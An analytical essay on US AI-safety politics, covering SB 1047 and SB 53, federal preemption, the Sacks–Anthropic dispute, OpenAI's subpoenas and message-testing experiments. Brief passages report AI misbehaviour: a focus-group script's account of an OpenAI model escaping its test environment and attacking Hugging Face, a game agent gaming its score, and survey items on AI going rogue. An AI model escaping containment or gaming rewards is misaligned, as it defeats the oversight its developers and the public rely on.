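The question in AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) described a law that would require safety tests and "create liability for AI model developers if their models cause catastrophic harm". It then presented supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, followed by opponents' arguments, including that supporters were "fear mongering" and that the law would hit small and open-source developers hardest.

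The Bold Decision question, as given in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), presented no argument for the bill. It said the bill would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and that small start-ups would "potentially pay tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they failed to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". It added that companies might leave California and take jobs with them. The previous question had told respondents that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in the state within five years. Respondents therefore judged a bill that fined small start-ups, which SB 1047 didn't do, and even then opposition fell short of a majority.

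The September wording deserves the most weight, because a critic helped choose it. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, the question listed the bill's protocols, audits, certification and new state board. It gave the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons as the argument for the bill, and the risk that the law would concentrate power in the industry and harm open-source AI as the argument against. It didn't mention the $100 million threshold, which would probably have reassured some people who opposed the bill.

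Other answers suggest that few people held firm views. In July, 59% supported the bill when they first read about it, but only 47% of the same sample said their representatives should vote for it, and 38% weren't sure. In September, supporters led by 37 points on the first question. The lead fell to 15 points after respondents read which politicians, researchers and groups supported and opposed the bill, along with more of their arguments. The names and the arguments may each have contributed to the fall, but the question didn't separate their effects. A campaign that reached many voters could probably have narrowed the gap, though the public started out in favour.

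### Richard Ngo's argument about power

While the bill was before the Assembly, Ngo (2024), a researcher at OpenAI, suggested that the safety community was provoking some of the hostility itself. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, he called the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. His examples were raising large sums of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, favouring job candidates who worry about AI risk, and trying to keep research and model weights private. He didn't accuse anyone of selfishness, and accepted that every group needs some power to get anything done. But he thought the safety community sought more power than most advocacy groups because it felt unusual urgency, judged actions mainly by their results and concentrated on recruiting elites.

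His second claim was that the world defends itself against such groups. Outsiders can't verify anyone's motives, and people who want power for its own sake also offer good arguments, so it makes sense for outsiders to ask who would gain power from a proposal as well as whether the reasons for it are sound. Ngo saw the movement for open-source AI and the hostile press coverage of safety funders as examples of this defence. He advised safety advocates to inform the public, to support measures that stop anyone from gaining too much power, and to care more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already worry about AI.

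Some critics of AI safety did write as Ngo described. In *The Threat of "AI Safety" to American AI Leadership*, published in The National Interest, Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute blamed new AI rules on a small, well-financed lobby that wanted to centralise control of the technology. In intergroup threat theory, this is a realistic threat. McBride also thought the evidence of catastrophic risk was scant, so readers can't tell from the essay whether fear of the lobby or disbelief in the danger came first.

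Some readers of Ngo's post objected that every political movement seeks influence, and that he had offered no measurements showing that the safety community sought more than, say, environmental groups, which have tried to reorganise whole economies. Ngo replied that he had compared it only with most advocacy groups, but his evidence for that was still a list of examples. Others pointed out that OpenAI was itself trying to build an extraordinarily powerful technology, and that his advice would suit a company that preferred weaker critics. Ngo added a note about his employer. The conflict of interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument false.

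A more serious reply was that any rule that makes companies pay for the risks they impose will anger them, however modest its supporters are. Polluters fought environmental laws for that reason. A later reviewer of the post thought AI safety would become partisan anyway once voters cared about it, because most prominent issues in American politics now divide along party lines. If so, the public attention that advocates need to pass a law would also divide the public.

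SB 1047 only partly supports Ngo's argument. The Center for AI Safety's director helped write the bill, which critics could fairly call influence. But the bill reserved one of the board's nine seats for an AI safety expert and others for the AI industry and the open-source community, and it barred members from having a financial interest in the companies they regulated. If opponents mainly feared the advocates' power, replacing the Frontier Model Division with this board should have calmed some of them. There is little sign that it did, although people who expected the law to expand may not have believed that the advocates' power would stay limited.

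### The veto and the bill that passed

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, accepted that there was a problem to solve. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said the state might have to act alone if Congress didn't. But he objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model. It would apply strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not the system handled sensitive data or made critical decisions.

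Newsom's two objections conflict, since meeting the first would extend the law to more developers and meeting the second would exempt many uses. They are compatible if rules should follow risk rather than size. But that approach is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which may write recipes for one customer and help another plan a cyberattack. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, also argued that Newsom exaggerated its strictness, because it mostly required companies to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. According to The American Prospect, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had both hired lobbyists with ties to Newsom, though we can't tell from his veto message whether they changed his mind.

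After the veto, Newsom proposed that researchers led by Li, one of the bill's best-known critics, develop new safeguards. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, also written by Wiener. Carnegie California (2025) names SB 53 as one of the policy innovations that might shape AI's future.

SB 53 met less resistance, most obviously because it asked for less. It includes no yearly audit, no shutdown duty and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The legislature also addressed several of the old complaints. According to the California State Assembly analysis, amendments required a safety framework only from large developers and gave developers with less than $500 million in revenue a lighter reporting duty. This made it much harder to claim that the bill would crush start-ups. The amendments also exempted false statements made in good faith, which addressed the fear behind the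 prison claim, and cut the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

So much changed between SB 1047 and SB 53 that nobody can tell which change mattered most. Lower costs would please a company that cared about money, and a weaker state role would reassure one that feared regulators. Li's part in the preparations may have won over some people who hadn't trusted Wiener's office. Group identity alone explains the difference in reception less well, because Wiener wrote both bills and safety groups sponsored both. If opponents had been reacting mainly to the people behind SB 1047, they should have fought SB 53 just as hard.

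## The fight over state laws in 2025 and the charge that safety advocates are the danger

While California was working on SB 53, Republicans in Congress sought preemption, a federal law or order that would stop all states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. Congress dropped the idea twice in 2025, and in December President Trump issued an executive order instead. Much of the argument was about compliance costs and China, but people on each side also described the other as dangerous. Some of the industry's angriest critics were conservatives.

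### The ten-year moratorium

The budget bill that the House passed in May 2025 included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to Carnegie California, it would have stopped state and local governments from "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and automated decision systems. It exempted only general laws that weren't about AI and laws meant to spread the use of AI. The moratorium therefore covered rules on hiring software and deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) as well as catastrophic risk, so people with no interest in frontier models had a reason to fight it.

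In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to federal broadband funding. The parties disagreed about how much money was at stake, as Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) explains. The bill offered $500 million to states that didn't heavily regulate AI companies. Democrats thought it would also let the Commerce Department take back some of the broadband programme's existing $42.45 billion.

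Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the Senate's text would weaken state laws on children's safety and privacy, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill* (Gross, 2025) describes her compromise with Cruz, a five-year moratorium with exceptions for some laws on children and deepfakes. The deal soon collapsed, and Blackburn joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, in proposing to remove the moratorium. The Senate agreed on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

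The 99-1 count overstates the opposition, since Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. The opposition in the weeks before the vote is better evidence of a Republican split. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, which gives Cantwell's account, lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and the conservative Heritage Foundation among the opponents. The governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers as well as their constituents. Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), by contrast, called the moratorium the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta.

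### The patchwork and the race with China

Supporters of preemption argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and let China catch up. That autumn, Trump wrote that the country needed one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes".

People who complain about a patchwork of state laws may mean that differing rules are expensive to follow. A start-up selling hiring software across the country might have to satisfy several definitions of discrimination with few lawyers to help. Or they may mean that one strict state ends up governing everyone, because a developer releases the same model nationwide. If all fifty states copied California's SB 53 word for word, the expense of differing rules would disappear, but California's legislators would still have written the country's rules. Better coordination among states wouldn't resolve this second complaint,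 because it is about power.

For frontier models, the patchwork of state laws was still mostly hypothetical. When Trump wrote his post, California's was the only state frontier-model law that a governor had signed. The White House counted more than 1,000 state AI bills, but that figure covers bills introduced, and most bills fail. Businesses that use AI for hiring or insurance had a stronger complaint, since several states already regulated those uses.

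The argument about China depends on how long a rule would delay new models. A law that delayed each model by a year could change which country leads, while a requirement to publish a safety plan probably wouldn't. The supporters quoted in these debates didn't estimate the delay. Experiments by Veitch and colleagues suggest the argument may persuade some voters anyway.

Defenders of state laws pointed to the problems those laws already addressed, and Cantwell named robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told S&P Global (2025) that preemption would damage state laws on children, privacy and workers facing automation. Their best argument was that Congress had no rules ready. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* says preemption failed twice in Congress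 because each proposal would have blocked state laws without a meaningful federal standard to replace them. A strict federal law could also have given companies uniform rules, but companies that wanted few rules would have preferred the moratorium.

### The defence bill and the executive order

In November, Trump asked Congress to put preemption in the annual defence bill or pass it separately. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, led the final push, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress again drops bid to block state AI laws*. Several Republican lawmakers and governors objected again, as did Democrats. On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it.

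The White House had meanwhile circulated a draft executive order (Hendrix, 2025, *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*). The draft attributed the laws of California and Colorado to "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Sacks had used similar wording against one company, Anthropic, a month earlier.

Trump signed a revised version on 11 December. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doesn't contain that phrase, but it makes a different accusation, that state laws increasingly force companies to "embed ideological bias" in their models. Its main instructions were:

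- The attorney general would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws, and the states on that list would lose some broadband money.
- Two federal agencies would consider national rules on disclosure and deception that could override state ones.
- White House advisers would draft a law for Congress that preempts conflicting state laws.

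The order didn't cancel any state law. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology had said, in response to the draft, that a president cannot preempt state laws by executive order. The task force would have to win in court, and Congress would still have to pass the proposed law. But the threat to funding was substantial, because states expected to have about $21 billion left after paying for broadband construction.

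Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the final order, unlike the draft, exempts state laws on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI from preemption by the proposed law. The firm also reports that opposition in Congress, including from Republicans, had delayed the order. The exemptions met some of the conservatives' objections but did not mention catastrophic risk. The order also required the Commerce Department to flag laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to report information, and reporting is much of what SB 53 requires.

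### Sacks and Anthropic

The accusation against Anthropic followed an essay by its co-founder Jack Clark in *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025). Clark compared people to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark are real creatures. He called himself a technological optimist who was also "deeply afraid", and urged the public to make AI companies publish data on jobs, mental health and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

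On 14 October Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also mainly blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming start-ups. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, criticized a broader "AI safety industrial complex". He argued that its members had traditionally sided with the left and were using their influence in California to make law for the whole country (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Krishnan was describing a realistic threat, meaning a threat to a group's power or resources, and he gave Republicans a partisan reason to distrust anyone who supported the rules.

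Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a week later. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, made these points:

- Anthropic preferred one federal standard and had proposed one, but wouldn't wait for Congress while AI moved so fast.
- SB 53 exempted smaller companies, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.
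- Tens of thousands of start-ups were its customers, so harming them made no sense.
- Selling advanced chips to China endangered American leadership far more than a state law limited to the largest companies.

He also stressed what the company shared with the administration, including a $200 million defence agreement and praise for Trump's AI plan.

Amodei's argument about start-ups was stronger. The law includes an exemption for them, and although a start-up might still suffer indirectly, Sacks would need to show how. It is less clear whether SB 53 helps Anthropic against other large companies. A company that already publishes its safety plans has little more to do, while a rival that doesn't may have to hire staff, so Anthropic could gain from the law without having planned to.

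The claim that Anthropic uses fear as a tactic is harder to settle. Clark recalled that he and Amodei had written in 2016 about a boat in a video game that kept setting itself on fire to score points instead of finishing its race. That was years before Anthropic existed, which counts against the idea that they invented the danger to win regulations. But Clark also wrote that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" and that advocates should have policies ready. Readers who already suspected him could take this as a plan to exploit fear, while others could see ordinary preparation for an accident he sincerely expected.

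Most of the people who joined in had a stake. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", disclosed that his firm had invested in it. Musk, who endorsed Sacks, ran a competing AI company. Sacks called Hoffman a leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, which moved the argument even further from what SB 53 required. Ten months later, after leaving his White House role, Sacks was still making the same charge, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

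### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI suspected that some of its critics were working for a rival. Its lawyers used Musk's lawsuit against the company to demand documents from non-profits. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven received subpoenas.

One was Encode, a three-person group that had worked on SB 53. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that in early August 2025, while the bill was before the legislature, OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy came to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. The subpoenas covered any role Musk had played in founding Encode and any communications with him or with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin answered that no such documents existed, according to TheZvi's *OpenAI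 #15*, a post hostile to OpenAI. In October, Calvin publicly accused the company of intimidation.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had itself joined the dispute by filing a brief that supported some of Musk's arguments. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he added that sheriffs routinely deliver subpoenas and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only suggested how to harmonise it with other standards.

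Kwon's explanation is reasonable about Encode and Musk, because a party to a lawsuit may want to know who is behind an outside group that takes the other side. It fits less well with the demand sent to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another watchdog. Johnston wrote that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". Instead, by his account in Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025), OpenAI wanted what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

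A broad subpoena doesn't prove an intent to intimidate, because lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get. But whatever the motive, a small non-profit has to pay a lawyer to respond, and its sources may stop talking if they think OpenAI will read their messages. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that it didn't "seem great". Both sides perceived what intergroup threat theory calls a realistic threat. OpenAI feared that a rival was hiding behind charities, while the charities feared a rich company using the courts against them.

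### Leading the Future

The industry was also preparing to fight over the issue in elections. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, or political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It announced more than $100 million in initial funding. Early backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and investor Ron Conway. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donation doesn't establish OpenAI's position.

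Leading the Future said it aimed to elect candidates of either party who favour AI development, win a national framework and oppose a patchwork of state laws. It presented lighter rules as a way to create jobs and stay ahead of China. Its founders modelled it on Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry had used to support friendly candidates and defeat critics in 2024. Many donors had a clear financial interest because they owned shares in companies that state laws might cover. Some also believed, as Andreessen had argued in 2023, that slowing AI leads to deaths.

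The 2026 elections would show how much its spending could influence voters. Meanwhile, the strongest resistance to its agenda within the Republican Party came from people who weren't worried about compliance costs.

### AI companies as enemies of faith, family and nation

At the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025, speakers described AI companies much as Sacks would soon describe safety advocates. The conference gathers politicians and writers who put nation, religion and family ahead of free markets. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, called AI developers "traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith" and wanted conservatives to fight a holy war against them. After Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, compared technology founders to the Founding Fathers, Miller confronted him and said the industry consisted mostly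 of "globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists".

Other speakers worried about work and power. Senator Josh Hawley argued that AI was operating against "the working man" and in favour of a rich elite. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, didn't want people in Silicon Valley making decisions for the country. Michael Toscano, who directs a technology programme at the Institute for Family Studies, urged conservatives to learn from labour unions. He also rejected the argument about China, complaining that Americans would have to give up a happier future for their children in order to win.

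These speeches combined realistic threats, to jobs and children, with symbolic ones, to religion and national loyalty. They help explain why fear of China didn't unite Republicans behind preemption. A voter who thinks AI companies are disloyal may not see helping them beat China as patriotic. Trump seems to have tried to win such voters back by arguing that states were creating "Woke AI", in a post quoted in *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025), an article in the religious conservative outlet The Washington Stand.

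But people can oppose AI companies without supporting safety regulation. A company could satisfy people who dislike its chatbot's politics by changing the chatbot's answers, but that wouldn't stop a model from helping someone build a weapon. Miller talked about human extinction, but he already belonged to the AI safety community and isn't typical of national conservatives. The alliance between the two groups was strongest when they only had to oppose something, as with the moratorium, and they would find it harder to write a law together.

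### The Institute for Family Studies survey

The institute then surveyed almost 6,200 Americans to test whether voters shared these views, using a national sample and larger samples in Michigan and five Republican-leaning states. The results appear in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026). The institute had already campaigned against preemption, and Toscano, the report's lead author, had spoken at the conference. The report doesn't name the polling firm. Its authors say they tried to word the questions neutrally.

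Of the voters surveyed, 71% saw AI as "a big threat" or "concerning", while 21% found it intriguing and 8% exciting. The survey also presented quotations without naming the speakers.

| Speaker | Main point of the quotation | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI builders must cultivate moral judgement | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and improve lives | 38% |
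| David Sacks | Remove red tape so that US companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Only 21% disagreed with Sacks, so more people accepted his argument than rejected it, which weakens Toscano and Stone's conclusion that Americans are sceptical of accelerationism. The pope's statement is also much easier to agree with than a demand to cut red tape. Removing the names was useful because respondents couldn't follow a familiar politician, but it also means the results can't show how Republicans would react on learning that the argument against red tape came from Trump's adviser.

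The survey gives better evidence on liability. About 70% of respondents supported major fines or penalties if an AI gave instructions to a terrorist, 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% if it persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Only 43% wanted major penalties for incorrect study help. So respondents distinguished serious harms from minor ones, and their concern extended well beyond harm to children.

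In an experiment, each respondent read about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one randomly chosen position on AI and said whether it made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. In strongly Republican states, Trump voters said they were less likely to vote for a Republican who supported preemption, but in Democratic-leaning states they said they were more likely to. The second result conflicts with the report's claim that no pro-AI position helps a politician. People are also poor at predicting their own votes, and a real candidate has positions on other issues that may matter more to them.

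### Attacks on AI companies

A few people went beyond political opposition. In November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside their offices after an alleged threat from a former member of Stop AI, a protest group. Stop AI said that he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and that it had warned the police and AI companies about him. The group reaffirmed its own commitment to nonviolence.

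In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the suspect had earlier told podcast journalists that AI would probably end the human race. The suspect had also written a manifesto that listed AI leaders to kill.

Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues that apocalyptic language makes such attacks more likely. People who expect the end of the world may accept greater risks and decide that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She compares them with the Islamic State and Theodore Kaczynski, who spent nearly 20 years bombing people he associated with modern technology. She wants AI leaders to remain open about risks but describe them soberly.

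Her mechanism is plausible, and the suspect's stated belief fits it. But Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans thought they were living in the end times. That would be around 100 million adults, almost none of whom attack anyone, so the belief alone predicts very little. Personal history, mental illness or contact with a violent group may matter more. Her other recent example, the Zizians, is even weaker evidence. Abrams links six deaths to this small group, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity, but the dead included a landlord and a Border Patrol agent, and none was an AI executive.

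Someone who thinks the danger is real would also answer that silence is harmful, because voters can't demand protection from a risk they haven't heard about. Many of the alarming statements Abrams quotes came from people who run or fund AI companies, including Altman and Musk. If such language does encourage violence, safety advocates and the industry that accuses them of spreading fear share the responsibility.

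Encode's work on a bill and the petrol bomb thrown at Altman's home both grew out of concern about AI, but describing them as one movement makes every advocate look like a physical threat. According to intergroup threat theory, this would increase hostility towards people who only want an audit law. Advocates can reduce the risk by condemning attacks quickly and reporting threats, as Stop AI did, and by giving frightened supporters something lawful to do.

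## Experiments on how to present AI risk and AI rules

Abrams wants AI leaders to describe the dangers soberly, but advocates may fear that sober messages won't persuade anyone. Researchers have begun to test how different messages work. Their studies measured different outcomes, which is why the results seem to conflict. A voter may worry about AI (concern), want a law about it (support for a rule), say she would sign a petition for that law (willingness to act) and then sign it (action). Campaigns lose people at every step, so a message that makes more people worry may not produce more signatures.

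### Fear, hope and support for a regulator

For a dissertation at the University of Oxford, a master's student randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read an article and the fourth read none. Every article explained that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. The fearful version dealt only with the dangers, the hopeful version stressed promising work on preventing them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope. Lightspeed Grants helped fund the study.

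The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article. Among people who read no article, 2% called the existential risk from AI extremely high, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. The fearful article also raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most.

Participants also said whether they would support a federal agency that regulated AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles weren't statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that hope works better than fear. People who felt more fear were more likely to want regulation. The hopeful article frightened people less, but it seems to have made up for this by persuading them that regulation could work. Readers also found it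 more credible than the fearful article.

If that is right, people are more willing to support a rule when they see both a danger and a workable remedy. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the articles had an effect, because the student assigned the articles but did not control whether readers came to believe in regulation. The student also used only one article for each emotion and admitted to testing many outcomes without firm hypotheses. Still, the articles changed opinions about policy, whereas Pauketat and colleagues' short descriptions of autonomous AI did not. Perhaps the articles worked because they described a catastrophe that a regulator might prevent, and not just an unsettling machine.

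Other researchers have measured only concern. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, and stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than stories with statistics did. Participants found the stories about individuals more vivid, which seemed to explain the difference.

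Measuring people before and after they read something, without a comparison group that reads nothing, can exaggerate the effect because participants can easily guess how the researcher expects their answers to change. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* describes a study of this kind, in which every American and Dutch participant received the same message about existential risk. The comparison between types of story is less prone to this problem, since readers of both types could make the same guess.

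### Extinction and nearer harms

Two tests then compared extinction with other dangers, and extinction came last in both. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, and the respondent picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

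The simplest score for a message in such a test takes the number of times people pick it as best, subtracts the number of times they pick it as worst, then divides by the number of times they see it. A message seen 100 times, and picked 40 times as best and 10 times as worst, would score 0.3. Forcing people to choose prevents them from calling every message important. But the score only compares the messages with each other, and the test had no control group, so it can't show whether even the winning message would make anyone act.

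Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. The think tank Centre for Future Generations ran the test with the Seismic Foundation and the campaign agency Blue State. Its summary, *From catastrophic to concrete*, calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the full results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The wording of single messages also mattered. One badly received line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, while the other two messages on that theme came out about even. The paper doesn't name a funder.

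Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, published a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about a harm from AI, and the lab then measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores seem to be relative to one another, so the 14 doesn't mean that only 14% of people would act on extinction.

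The lab had earlier asked donors for $52,750 for what appears to be this research. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its funding request on Manifund, listed the lab's recent supporters, including the Climate Emergency Fund and the Joseph Rowntree Foundation. The request predates the results, so it doesn't establish who paid for the trial. The lab preregistered the trial, which limits how much anyone's preferences could have shaped the analysis.

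The two tests had similar results for messages about extinction but differed on which message worked best. Messages about jobs did best in the United States but came well behind those about the environment in Britain. The American test had no environmental messages, so we can't tell how they would have done there. Timing probably matters too. While the British trial was running, a scandal broke over the chatbot Grok producing fake nude images, and more participants wrote angrily about children's safety. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

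Messages about catastrophe don't necessarily do as badly as messages about extinction. In the American test, messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Mass-casualty weapons are also closer than extinction to what the Illinois act covers, so its advocates could describe its purpose accurately without mentioning extinction.

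Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why the prospect of extinction doesn't move people. People defend themselves against reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with information that they can't relate to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred all three from research on other subjects. If the first reason means that people reject the warning, it fits poorly with the other experiments, in which the fearful article and Hoes and Gilardi's existential headlines both raised perceived risk. People may well accept that extinction is possible but see nothing they could do about it.

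The third reason is more plausible, though personal contact with AI doesn't always change political views. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv in which either a human manager or an algorithm assigned tasks to each of more than 1,500 workers. Weeks later, the experience had made little difference to the workers' views on using AI in public policy, whereas factual information could shift their views significantly. The experiment concerned government use of AI, not safety rules, but it gives some reason to doubt that people must experience a harm directly before they form a view on policy.

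### One sequence for conservatives and liberals

Campaigners can address both near and distant harms by starting with one and moving to the other. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and in August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show their reactions from moment to moment. The research firm doesn't name a client or give the number of participants.

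The sequence that worked with both sides had four steps. It opened with present problems, such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. Next came an emerging problem, an OpenAI model that had escaped its closed test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, a host for AI models. The script then turned to future catastrophes, including AI that threatens people without anyone directing it. It ended with six remedies:

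- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- Companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- They would also need a way to shut a system down in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass safety laws if Congress didn't.
- Citizens would have more say over data centres.

In the first round, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophe believable. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced them with an account of the Hugging Face attack, and people who might have dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering took them seriously. Most hadn't heard of the attack before.

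This looks like evidence that belief about risk matters, because people responded to an event they accepted as real. It may also be evidence about the messenger, since the new script no longer relied on conservatives trusting the heads of AI companies. Between the rounds, the firm also acknowledged that the story sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Without random assignment to the two scripts, nobody can say how much each change contributed.

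Participants in the first round supported the six remedies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey or that the government could enforce the rules competently. An advocate who has to shorten a message might therefore do better to cut the extinction argument than the description of what the rule requires.

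### Political speeches in three countries

The largest of these experiments tested what happens when politicians take up the subject. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned some participants to read a short speech by an invented politician with no party label, while a control group read no speech. The Italian province of Bolzano funded the work, and the ROCKWOOL Foundation Berlin paid Battiston's salary.

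All three speeches were about automation, AI and work. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the balanced speech, the politician called the future uncertain, gave both sets of predictions and promised both kinds of policy. None of the speeches covered catastrophe, so the results apply to AI safety regulation only indirectly.

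Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, gave reasons, and chose whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign. The table shows how many percentage points each speech raised or lowered these shares.

| Speech | Wanted intervention | Mentioned job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
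|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 |

To judge these numbers, one needs to know how far two groups would differ by luck alone. The control group had 3,304 people and each speech had about 2,700 readers. If about 64% of people want intervention, the standard error of the difference between two such groups is:

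√(0.64 × 0.36 × (1/3,304 + 1/2,700)) ≈ 0.0125, or 1.25 percentage points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, about 2.4 points. The pessimistic speech's effect of 6.7 points is almost three times that margin, and the true effect plausibly lies between about 4.3 and 9.1 points. The optimistic speech's effect is plausibly a fall of between 0.2 and 5 points, so it is only just statistically significant by the usual test.

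Results for the separate countries make the optimistic speech look weaker still as a general finding.

| Country | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −5.7 | +2.8 | +6.3 |
| Germany | −2.4 | +0.3 | +2.7 |
| Italy | +0.4 | +8.5 | +10.8 |

Optimism clearly reduced the demand for intervention only in the United States. In Germany, none of the three speeches had a statistically significant effect. But each country had only about a third of the participants, so these estimates are rough, and Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences between countries overall. They also found no significant differences by political ideology. The speeches came from a politician with no party label, however, and people on the left and right might react differently if they knew whose speech it was.

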